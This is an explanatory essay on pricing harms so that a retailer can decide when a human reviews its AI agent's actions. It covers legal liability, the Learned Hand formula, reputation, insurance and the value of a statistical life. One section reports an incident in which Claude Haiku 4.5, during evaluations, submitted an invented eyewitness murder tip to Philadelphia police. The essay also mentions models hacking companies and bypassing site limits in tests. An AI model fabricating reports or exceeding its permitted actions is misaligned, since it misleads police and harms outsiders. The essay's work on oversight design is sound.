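| Harm to 500 customers | $0 | $57,500 | $480,000 |
| Harm price L | $20,000 | about $80,000 | $500,000 |
| Review threshold p* | 0.03% | 0.0075% | 0.0012% |
| As a rate | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| Error-free e-mails needed to show the agent is safe enough | 10,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 |

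The provisional $80,000 turns out to be a reasonable middle price, although IBM's cost per record was a poor reason for choosing it.

The high price is 25 times the low one, but the decision may be the same. If the agent had a 2% chance of sending the file to the wrong address, the retailer would send the e-mail to a reviewer at all three prices. If it sent 6,000 such e-mails a year, the retailer would need 20 months without an error to justify dropping the review at the low price, and more than 40 years at the high one.

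The price matters more once the retailer has a filter on outgoing mail. In the earlier FAIR example, one e-mail in 30,000 caused a leak. That rate is below the low and middle thresholds and above the high one. Review is worth its cost when the leak costs more than $180,000, which is the retailer's own $20,000 plus $320 for each customer. The retailer therefore does not need an exact price and only has to decide whether the average customer's loss is above or below $320. That amount is about three times the German award and equals four months of the payment that Winegar and Sunstein's median respondent demanded.

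## Pricing harm to outsiders and damage to reputation

The customers in the leaked file have accounts with the retailer, so they will probably hear about the leak and can shop elsewhere. An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with the company that runs it. Suppose the support agent can add suspected fraudsters to a list that the retailer shares with other shops and lenders. If it adds an innocent woman, those shops and lenders turn down her orders and credit applications for months, which costs her $3,000.

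If the retailer counts only its own losses, it will price this mistake at its expected liability, which is the compensation it might owe multiplied by the chance of having to pay. To be compensated, the woman must discover the list, bring a claim and prove that the entry caused the refusals. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 20% and 50%, she has a 3% chance of compensation.

| | Retailer's losses only | Everyone's losses |
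|---|---|---|
| Harm price L | $90 | $3,000 |
| Review threshold p* | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Harm a $3 review prevents, if 1% of entries are wrong | $0.45 | $15 |

Each of the three steps can fail in practice. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests and that two of the companies didn't notice. Suing may not be worthwhile, since 20 hours of a lawyer's time at the $149 an hour given earlier would cost the woman almost $3,000, about as much as she lost. Proof can also be hard, because although an agent's owner is clearly responsible for what it does, agents leave thin records and don't behave the same way every time, as the actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

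Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding more in the cases they do hear. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) recommends dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. Here that would mean an award of $100,000, which would bring the retailer's expected liability back to $3,000. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Even if the woman received her loss plus nine times that amount in punitive damages, the expected liability would be only $900.

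### The argument over standing

The case for counting only the retailer's losses is that the retailer pays the reviewers, its managers answer to its owners, and lawmakers are responsible for deciding what companies owe strangers. This is persuasive when the law makes companies pay for the harm they do. But the woman has only a 3% chance of compensation, so she bears almost all of the harm. Unlike a customer, she also never agreed to the retailer's terms or benefited from its prices.

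Managers may worry that rivals who skip these reviews will undercut them. That is a reason to require every business to do the reviews, but a weak one when the reviews are cheap. If the agent adds 200 names a month, reviewing them all costs $600.

Counting everyone's gains and losses also makes mistaken refunds look almost harmless. A $50 refund that nobody was owed costs the retailer $50 and leaves a customer $50 richer, so the total loss is close to zero and no review of a refund could ever pay for itself. *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) discusses the similar question of whether a thief's gains should count. Excluding a thief's gains seems reasonable, but it is harder to justify excluding the gains of a customer who was refunded by mistake and hasn't stolen anything.

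The retailer could count all of its own losses and all the harm it does to others, without subtracting the windfalls its mistakes give to other people. Although a government economist would not calculate the total this way, the method matches the common view that people may protect their own money but may not ignore the damage they do to others. The retailer would also have to count the customer's wait and the reviewer's stress, because these are harms that review does to other people.

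### The Learned Hand formula

American negligence law has a rule much like the review rule. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which the court had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. The barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had moved its mooring lines. It hit a tanker, began to leak and sank with its cargo of flour. The man whose job was to stay aboard had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been there he could have called for help in time.

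Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect someone aboard during working hours.

The formula leaves out the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. If an action has an expected loss of $5, skipping a $3 review is negligent under the formula, even though a reviewer who catches half of all harmful actions would prevent only $2.50 of expected harm. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, the same review would be worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeded about $22. Economists usually avoid this problem by comparing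 the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which gives the review rule.

The L in Hand's formula is the victim's whole loss, however unlikely the victim is to sue. A retailer that wants to meet the legal standard of care therefore has to use $3,000 for the woman on the fraud list, even if it expects to pay $90. But a court applies the formula only when someone brings a case, so the standard doesn't force the retailer to use the higher figure.

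In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to people who supervise AI and finds both B and P hard to determine. Htin argues that if a hospital uses a program because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, the burden of checking its output approaches infinity, and the formula then excuses the hospital. The review rule describes the problem better. A doctor can look at the scan for five minutes, so the burden is five minutes, but the review is useless because the catch rate is zero. Other precautions, such as testing the program on known cases, may still be worth their cost.

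P is uncertain because few organisations publish their AI failures. Htin warns that courts may assume, because an accident happened, that somebody was careless, and proposes that companies report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Another remedy is to make cases easier to prove. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product caused the harm if technical complexity makes that excessively difficult for the victim to prove. If a similar presumption raised the woman's chance of proving her case from 50% to 90%, the retailer's expected liability would rise from $90 to $162. That is still far below $3,000, because the presumption doesn't help people who never discover the list or can't afford to sue.

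The reviewer may also be blamed. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls people in this position "liability sponges". If the retailer's reviewers risk losing their jobs over an error they had two minutes to find, that risk is also a cost of review, and the retailer will miss it if it looks only at its own accounts.

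### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website had given no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

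The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched their tip records for the submission, and Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) adds that they met Anthropic representatives. Anthropic began changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

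The table sets these costs beside what would probably have happened in two other cases.

| Who | What it cost them | If Anthropic had never found the tip | If a detective had followed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An investigation, new safeguards, evaluations without live web access, bad publicity | Nothing | The same costs, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| The police | A search of their records, a meeting, public statements | Nothing | Hours spent on a false lead |
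| The victim's family | Perhaps some distress, though the police didn't disclose which murder it was | Nothing | False hope |
| Someone who happened to be on that street | Nothing | Nothing | Questioning, or worse |

In this case, Anthropic probably lost more than everyone else combined, so counting only its losses as the operator wouldn't have set the price too low. But Anthropic bore those losses because it found the tip itself and reported it. The police did not know that a machine had written to them, so a company that cared only about its own losses would have had a reason not to look.

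Anthropic's costs are also hard to assign to this one tip because the new safeguards respond to all four kinds of behaviour covered in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These include running commands on someone else's server and accessing data that its owner charges for.

The same report fairly describes the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", but a harm price has to average over all the possible results of a false tip, including those where a spam filter misses it. If one false tip in five got through, and each of those took four hours of a detective's time at $100 an hour, the average cost to the police alone would be $80 per false tip. With the retailer's review cost and catch rate, the threshold would be 7.5%.

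The price hardly matters for a tip like this one. A language model can't have seen anyone on a street, so any eyewitness account it sends must be false, and a deny rule is enough to block it. The retailer's agent is a harder case because it might report a real customer for something that looks like fraud.

### Measuring reputation with share prices

When an agent's mistake becomes public, the company may also lose the trust of people it does business with. The usual way to put a dollar value on this is an event study, which compares a company's share return after the news with the return that the market's movement would predict:

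abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The analyst estimates α and β from an earlier period. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market return is zero. Suppose a retail chain worth $2 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day it discloses a mistake, the market rises by 0.5%, so the analyst expects its shares to rise by 0.6%, but they fall by 1.4%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $40 million relative to the chain's expected value.

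Only part of that loss is reputational, because investors also expect fines and repair costs. The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors subtract these and treat the remainder as the reputational loss. If the chain expects $6 million in fines and settlements and $4 million in repairs, $30 million remains. The remainder also includes any errors in the other figures, including any overreaction by investors.

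Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied the method to 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts. For every dollar the false accounts had added to a company's value, the company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss, and damage to reputation accounted for $2.71.

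Reputational losses are much smaller when the victims are outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much in market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damage to their reputations. In Britain, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that reputational losses averaged almost nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors. The woman on the fraud list is neither a customer nor an investor, so the retailer can't assume that damage to its reputation will make up for the liability it escapes.

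Data breaches affect customers, but the company's losses depend on what leaks. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, studied attacks on listed American companies from 2005 to 2017. When attackers took personal financial information, the company's shares fell about 0.8% more than predicted over three days, a loss of roughly $500 million for the average company. This was far more than the attack's direct cost. Sales growth also slowed at large companies and at retailers. Attacks that didn't expose such information had no clear effect on share prices.

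*Do Data Breaches Damage Reputation?* (Makridis, 2021) used measures of reputation instead of share prices for 45 companies between 2002 and 2018. Reputation fell by 5% to 9% after the largest and most prominent breaches, but there was no comparable fall after ordinary ones. Both studies suggest that a leak of 500 names, addresses and orders would do little lasting damage to the retailer's reputation unless it became a news story.

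Evidence on how AI mistakes damage reputation is mostly anecdotal. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard. The error harmed nobody, and investors were probably worried about Google's position in search, since Microsoft had announced a rival product the day before. Researchers can't separate these explanations, or detect a small effect, from a single event. If a share typically moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, they need around 70 comparable events to distinguish an average fall of 0.8% over three days from chance. There are probably still too few agent mistakes at listed companies that have a clear date and don't coincide with other big news. A small retailer has no traded shares, so it would have to count the customers who leave.

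### Counting lost customers once

About $50 of IBM's $160 a record is lost business, which includes lost customers. If the retailer used IBM's figure to price its leak at $80,000 and then added $25,000 for damage to its reputation, it would count the lost customers twice. Adding a fall in market value would double-count even more, because share prices reflect everything investors expect a breach to cost, including lawyers and fines. Karpoff's method subtracts fines and repairs from that fall, but the remainder still includes the lost customers.

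The middle price in the previous section also came to about $80,000, but it left out lost business, so the retailer can add that once. Suppose 25 of the 500 customers leave, and each would have brought in $40 of profit a year for three years. The retailer loses $3,000. (Using their spending instead of the profit on it would overstate the loss, since the retailer no longer has to buy the goods.)

Most of that $3,000 is a loss only to the retailer. If a customer who would have brought in $120 of profit moves to a rival that earns $100 from her, society loses $20, plus perhaps $5 for her trouble in switching. The loss is even smaller if the rival takes better care of her data. Changing whose gains and losses count therefore raises some entries and lowers others.

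| | Retailer's losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, analysts, letters and calls | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm to 500 customers | $0 | $57,500 |
| Compensation, if one in ten claims €100 | $5,750 | $0 (customers gain what the retailer pays) |
| Customers who leave | $3,000 | $625 |
| Harm price L | $28,750 | about $78,000 |
| Review threshold p* | 0.021% | 0.0077% |

Counting everyone's losses makes the leak 2.7 times as expensive and the wrong entry on the fraud list 33 times as expensive. The increase is smaller for the leak because the retailer has to respond to it whether or not anyone sues.

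### What insurance prices reveal

Insurers have a financial reason to price an agent's mistakes accurately, because they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. Suppose the retailer pays $2,000 a year to insure against claims arising from its agent, and the insurer expects to pay out 60% of that, or $1,200. That is one cent for each of the agent's 120,000 actions a year. Because the figure averages probability times liability over vouchers, refunds and customer files, it doesn't give a separate price for each kind of action. It also excludes harm to people who never file a claim.

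The discount an insurer gives for a particular safeguard would be more informative. Htin argues that insurers in effect apply the Hand formula, because a company will adopt a safety measure that costs less than its premium, but the cost should be compared with the reduction in the premium. If reviewing all 6,000 e-mails with customer records costs $18,000 a year and lowers the premium by $500, the discount gives the retailer almost no reason to review them.

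Many insurers may stop covering these risks under ordinary policies. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

- One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and false arrest.
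- One removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

These are mostly harms to outsiders. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. They would therefore apply to a support agent built on a language model. The insurer Berkley has a separate exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional errors, that rules out claims from any use of AI.

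It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, predicted that 95% would do so immediately, but his business benefits if they do. In July 2026, a vice-president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many had. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover the agent's mistakes by default. The law firm Fenwick compares this "silent" cover with early cyber risk, which insurers also covered unintentionally before they wrote exclusions and separate policies. Silent cover costs the retailer nothing extra, but that isn't evidence that the agent's risk is low, because the insurer may never have considered the agent.

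Insurers that sell dedicated AI policies at least price the risk explicitly. Testudo designed its cover for companies that use another firm's AI, for example in a customer-service chatbot. The policy covers financial losses from wrong output, defamation, injury, property damage and leaked data. But Testudo won't insure developers that customise a foundation model to build a specific application, so the retailer might not qualify if it trained the agent on its own records. Munich Re and Armilla also sell cover for generative AI.

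These insurers have little to base their prices on. Lawsuits involving AI rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal, but that doesn't show how often an agent causes a loss, because nobody knows how many actions agents took. Many of the cases concern patents and copyright, which have nothing to do with refunds or customer files. Actuaries traditionally require 1,082 claims before an insurer relies on its own records alone, because that many claims put the estimated frequency within 5% of the true one nine times out of ten. With only ten claims, the margin is 52%. An insurer's customers will be using different models by the time it has collected a thousand claims.

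*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how to build a market for this insurance, adds that a few companies supply the models behind most agents, so many losses may occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If their mistakes are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If the claims instead come from a faulty model update that hits all 1,000 retailers one year in a hundred, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer needs enough capital to pay 1,000 claims at once. It has to charge for holding that capital, so the retailer could be quoted a high price even if the expected harm were small.

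## Pricing risks to life and health in cost-benefit analysis

The retailer's agent also answers questions about the products it sells. Suppose a customer asks whether she can leave a portable heater on overnight, and the agent wrongly says yes. Usually nothing happens, but occasionally such an answer will lead to a fatal fire, so the review formula has to include a price for a death. Governments have set such prices for decades to decide how much to spend on crash barriers and safer factories. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for one death.

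### What the $14.2 million means

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is this rate of exchange between money and small changes in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The life is "statistical" because nobody can tell which of the 100,000 people would have died.

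The VSL values reductions in risk, not life itself, and the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) acknowledges that the term often misleads people for this reason. The figure is not what someone would pay to escape certain death or what a court would award a family. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead used the victim's expected earnings, a method that assigns almost no cost to the death of a retired person.

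### Estimates from wages and surveys

The department's figure comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,420 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, the workers who take it accept the added risk at a rate of $14.2 million per expected death. Jobs also differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, industry and other factors.

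The method assumes that workers know the risks. If they think a job is half as dangerous as it is, the VSL estimated from their extra pay will be about half the true one. People who mind danger least are also more likely to take dangerous jobs, which lowers the estimate further. Studies of what people buy give only a minimum, since a cyclist who pays $50 for a helmet might have been willing to pay $200.

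Surveys can describe any risk exactly, but respondents don't have to pay what they promise, and the amounts they offer often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone might offer $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $120 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and the second implies $6 million.

The department identified 15 wage studies that used a complete count of deaths at work in the US and averaged nine of them. The nine estimates ran from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with an average of $9.1 million. The department left out two of the other studies because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, seemed implausibly high. That judgment may well be right, but including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million.

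Each year the department updates the figure with the formula

VSLₜ = VSL₀ × (Pₜ ÷ P₀) × (Iₜ ÷ I₀)^ε

Here P is the consumer price index, I is real earnings, and ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Researchers had estimated ε at 0.5 to well above 1, and the department chose 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%, so the VSL rose from $9.1 million to $9.6 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the latest result, $14.2 million for 2025. That figure is in current prices, but the nine studies report their results in dollars of 1997 to 2003, so it still depends on what workers accepted more than 20 years ago.

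The 2016 guidance called for analysts to repeat their calculations with values of $5.4 million and $13.4 million. Raising both by the same proportion as the main figure gives a range of about $8 million to $20 million today.

Other official values differ, partly because they refer to different years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance implied about $13 million for an adult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 version of the White House budget office's guidance mentions studies with values from $1 million to $10 million but doesn't tell agencies which to use. Australia's government has recommended A$5.7 million in 2024 dollars, or roughly US$4 million. Most of the gap between the Australian and American values probably comes from the choice of studies, since Americans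 don't earn three and a half times as much as Australians.

### Injuries and quality-adjusted life years

Far more people are injured than killed, but researchers have few estimates of what people would pay to avoid injuries of each severity. The Department of Transportation therefore prices an injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in worse health counts for less than one. If a person with 40 years to live suffers an injury that permanently lowers her quality of life from 1 to 0.9, she loses 4 of her 40 QALYs, or 10%. That is close to the department's fraction for a serious injury.

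The table applies the fractions from the 2016 guidance to the current VSL. The last column uses the retailer's review cost of $3 and catch rate of 0.5.

| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Harm price L | Review threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 1 in 111,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million | 1 in 249,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million | 1 in 630,000 |
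| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

An injured person usually has several injuries, but analysts should count only the worst.

Health services also use QALYs without pricing life. A treatment that costs $100,000 and adds five QALYs costs $20,000 per QALY, and a hospital can compare that with its other treatments. One drawback is that a year lived with a disability counts for less than a year in full health, so extending a disabled person's life appears to be worth less.

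### Twice the price for a child

In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew it on February 24, 2026, and returned to a single value for all ages.

The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives several reasons. The doubling came from only four surveys, some with the same authors. The surveys included parents in Milan and Orlando and concerned deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, not from products. Some of the differences between adults and children could have been due to chance. The value of a person's safety would also have halved on their 18th birthday. Other agencies use one value for everyone, and the commission feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on a disputed multiplier.

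Critics had already raised many of these points. The economists Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi called the evidence "very slim" and argued that a flexible multiplier could make bad regulations look worthwhile. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research behind the doubling, thought the true ratio was too uncertain to use in an agency's main results.

The charge of inflating benefits is weaker than the complaint about evidence, because the final guidance called for the doubled value in sensitivity analysis, where readers can compare it with the ordinary one. The withdrawal shows that nobody has a good measurement of the difference between how much people value children's safety and adults' safety, but it doesn't show that they value the two equally.

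Pricing each year of life equally would put a higher price on a child's death, since a child loses more years, but it would also put a much lower price on the death of a 75-year-old than on that of a 40-year-old. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a discount for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, the outcry was strong enough that agencies have avoided the idea since.

Doubling the price of a fatal risk to a child would lower the retailer's threshold for that risk from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 4.7 million. The dispute therefore matters only for answers whose risk lies between the two. A retailer that wants more caution on car seat questions can put them under an ask rule without claiming to know the value of a child's life.

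### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to express safety benefits in dollars, so they can be added to a decision's other costs and benefits. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the price of a heater for a million buyers and prevents one death. The rule costs $10 million and, at a VSL of $14.2 million, provides a benefit of $14.2 million, so it passes.

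That sum gives every dollar the same weight, whoever gains or loses it, as Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Some economists would give more weight to dollars gained or lost by poorer people. If the heater buyers earn half the typical income, and a dollar matters twice as much to them, the weighted cost is $20 million. The rule then fails if the person it saves has a typical income. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends such weights as a way to overcome bias against people with low incomes. Cordes replies that the evidence for any particular weights is weak and that a weighted total hides whether the gains exceed the costs. He would report the unweighted total first and then show who gains and who loses.

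Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) is already one such adjustment. Richer people will generally pay more for safety, so if the VSL depended on each person's income, endangering a poor customer would count as a smaller cost than endangering a rich one. The Department of Transportation rules this out by using the same value for everyone, and the retailer should too.

Analysts also discount later harms. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she can use a solvent without a mask, any resulting cancer may kill her 20 years from now. The price analysts assign to that death today depends heavily on the annual discount rate.

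| Discount rate | Who has used it | Price today of a death in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US budget office, 2023 guidance | $9.6 million |
| 3% | US budget office, 2003 guidance | $7.9 million |
| 3.5% | UK government | $7.1 million |
| 7% | US budget office, 2003 guidance | $3.7 million |

Cordes explains that the British rate is the sum of 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% for economic growth, since future generations will probably be richer. The American rates come from market returns. Discounting hardly changes the result in the heater example, because a fire would happen within days or months.

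American agencies now analyse proposed regulations under the September 2003 version of Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023 with one that lowered the discount rate, allowed income weights and gave agencies more scope to count effects abroad. In January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed the Office of Management and Budget to reinstate the 2003 version. The office did so on February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda up to late June 2026 includes no later change. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on discount rates.

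The restored Circular A-4 focuses on effects on US citizens and residents and asks agencies to report effects abroad separately. This is another rule about standing, and the retailer doesn't have to copy it, because a heater is as dangerous in Toronto as in Chicago.

### EPA's decision on air pollution

When an effect has no price, agencies are supposed to report it alongside the total. EPA moved a very large benefit into this category in January 2026. It had long estimated the dollar value of the deaths and illnesses that cleaner air prevents, but it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines. Health Policy Watch quotes the agency's promise to keep quantifying emissions until it is confident enough in its models to price the benefits again.

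Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent, according to Newsday.

EPA argues that dollar estimates of health benefits gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that leaving out a dollar value doesn't mean ignoring the effect on health. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the agency's reasoning. Health Policy Watch reports that the turbine rule has no analysis of health benefits at all.

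A range would have shown the uncertainty. If there is no figure, a reader who compares the total with the costs will treat the benefit as zero. The $77 was EPA's highest estimate, but even a tenth of it would have been several times the cost.

Officials can read about an unpriced benefit and take it into account, but an approval gate only compares numbers. If the retailer leaves the price of a fatal fire blank, the gate will let through every answer about heaters unless someone has written a separate rule for them.

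### The threshold for safety advice

For a death, the review formula gives

p* = $3 ÷ (0.5 × $14.2 million) = about 1 in 2.4 million

The retailer would need about 7 million answers without a death, or 59 years of the agent's work, to show from experience that the agent's answers are safer than that. But it can split the risk into the chance that an answer is wrong and the chance that a wrong answer kills someone.

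Suppose one in every 20,000 wrong answers about heaters leads to a death. The price of a wrong answer is then $14.2 million ÷ 20,000 = $710, and review is worthwhile if more than 0.85% of answers are wrong. If every death also comes with ten moderate injuries, the price rises to $1,044 and the threshold falls to 0.57%. The retailer can check the agent's error rate with a few thousand test questions.

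The one-in-20,000 estimate is much harder to check. If the true figure is one in 200,000, a wrong answer costs $71 before counting injuries, and the threshold is 8.5%. Using the low or high end of the VSL range only moves the threshold from 0.85% to about 1.5% or 0.6%. The retailer would therefore learn more from fire statistics and product recalls than from another study of wages.

Damage to the house is an extra cost because the value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't include it. Lost earnings aren't an extra cost, since people already consider them when deciding what safety is worth to them.

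The price also applies to risks caused by waiting for review. Suppose a customer writes at night that her heater smells of burning. The agent correctly advises her to unplug it, but the gate holds the reply until morning. If the delay raises her risk of death by one in a million, it costs $14.20, nearly five times as much as the review. The gate should release advice to unplug a product immediately and save reviews for answers that say a product is safe. For many of those answers, quoting the manufacturer's instructions would cost less than any review.

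### When the risk is imposed or large

Workers in the wage studies chose dangerous jobs and were paid for the danger. The customer's neighbour may die in the same fire without having chosen the risk or been paid for it. If he has a right not to face the risk, it should be valued by his willingness to accept. Wage studies measure willingness to accept only among people who took the dangerous jobs, and the neighbour might have refused one. For imposed risks, $14.2 million is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

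Some agencies also limit the risk that any one person may face. National Academies describes a 1994 policy under which EPA considered listing a waste as hazardous if it added more than 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime cancer risk, and presumed that it should list the waste if it added more than 1 in 10,000. The federal workplace safety regulator has used a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for fatal risks at work.

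An approval gate needs a limit like this because it evaluates each action separately. If each answer to a customer carries a 1-in-3-million risk of death, its expected loss is $4.73 and it goes out without review. A caterer who relies on 100 such answers faces a total risk of 1 in 30,000, more than three times the level at which EPA began to consider listing a waste. The retailer could keep a running total for each customer and send further answers to a reviewer once the total passes a limit.

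The VSL is least reliable when a large risk falls on one person. Suppose the retailer lets its agent restart a warehouse conveyor after a jam. A technician named on the work order is still inside the machine, and restarting it has a 1% chance of killing him. The expected loss based on the VSL is $142,000, the same as if 1,000 people each faced a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

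Each of the 1,000 people might accept $142 for the risk, but the technician might not accept $142,000 for his, and most people would not accept certain death for any payment. The Department of Transportation warns that a constant VSL stops being appropriate once the payment is a substantial part of a person's annual income. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the payment for a 1 in 1,000 risk is already $14,200.

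The technician is also an identified person, and people will usually spend far more to rescue someone they can name than to prevent a death among strangers. Rescuers don't call off a mine rescue because it has cost $14.2 million, for example. Some economists regard this as a bias, because the same money might save several people if spent on better ventilation. Others think that a person in danger has a special claim on those who can help. The retailer can avoid much of this disagreement by writing its rules in advance, when it doesn't yet know who will be in the machine. At that point, $14.2 million is a reasonable price to use in deciding how much to spend on sensors and locks.

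Knowing a person's name matters less than knowing how large the risk is. If the work order shows that the technician has gone home, the chance of harm may be close to zero. If it shows that he is still inside, a review isn't enough, because a catch rate of 0.5 would still leave him with a 1-in-200 risk of death. Even at the standard VSL, that is an expected loss of $71,000 in exchange for restarting a conveyor a little sooner, so the gate should block the restart.

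## Harms that resist a price

The false police report is the only entry in the retailer's original table that still has no price. Parts of the harm are easy to value, such as lost wages or a lawyer's bill. It is harder to put a price on being arrested for something you didn't do, and some people would refuse to name one.

They may have any of three objections in mind:

- A wrongful arrest and a reviewer's time have no common scale, which makes them incommensurable.
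- The two can't be compared at all, which makes them incomparable.
- Putting a price on a wrongful arrest is wrong, even if someone could work one out.

Writers use "incommensurable" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable only if neither is better and they aren't equally good. People who call something "priceless" could mean any of these senses, and an approval gate can handle some of them more easily than others.

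### Ranking without a scale

Someone can be sure that a night in jail is worse than a lost parcel without being able to say how many times worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that human goods are often like this. People value things in ways that don't reduce to one larger value, and no single metric measures everything they value.

Courts nevertheless award money for such harms. Radin (1993) describes two ways to understand this. If harm and dollars are commensurable, $50,000 can make up for a wrongful arrest. If they are not, the court awards the money to acknowledge the wrong, which the payment doesn't cancel, and the retailer can't use the award to measure what the accused person lost.

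The gate doesn't need a scale for the harm, because it only has to rank a review against a small chance of a false report. Suppose a manager would pay for a $3 review if one report in 100 were false, but not if one in 1,000 were. If reviews catch half of false reports, her answers imply a harm price between $600 and $6,000, even though she only ranked two pairs of options. The method fails only if she can't rank the options.

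### The lawyer and the clarinettist

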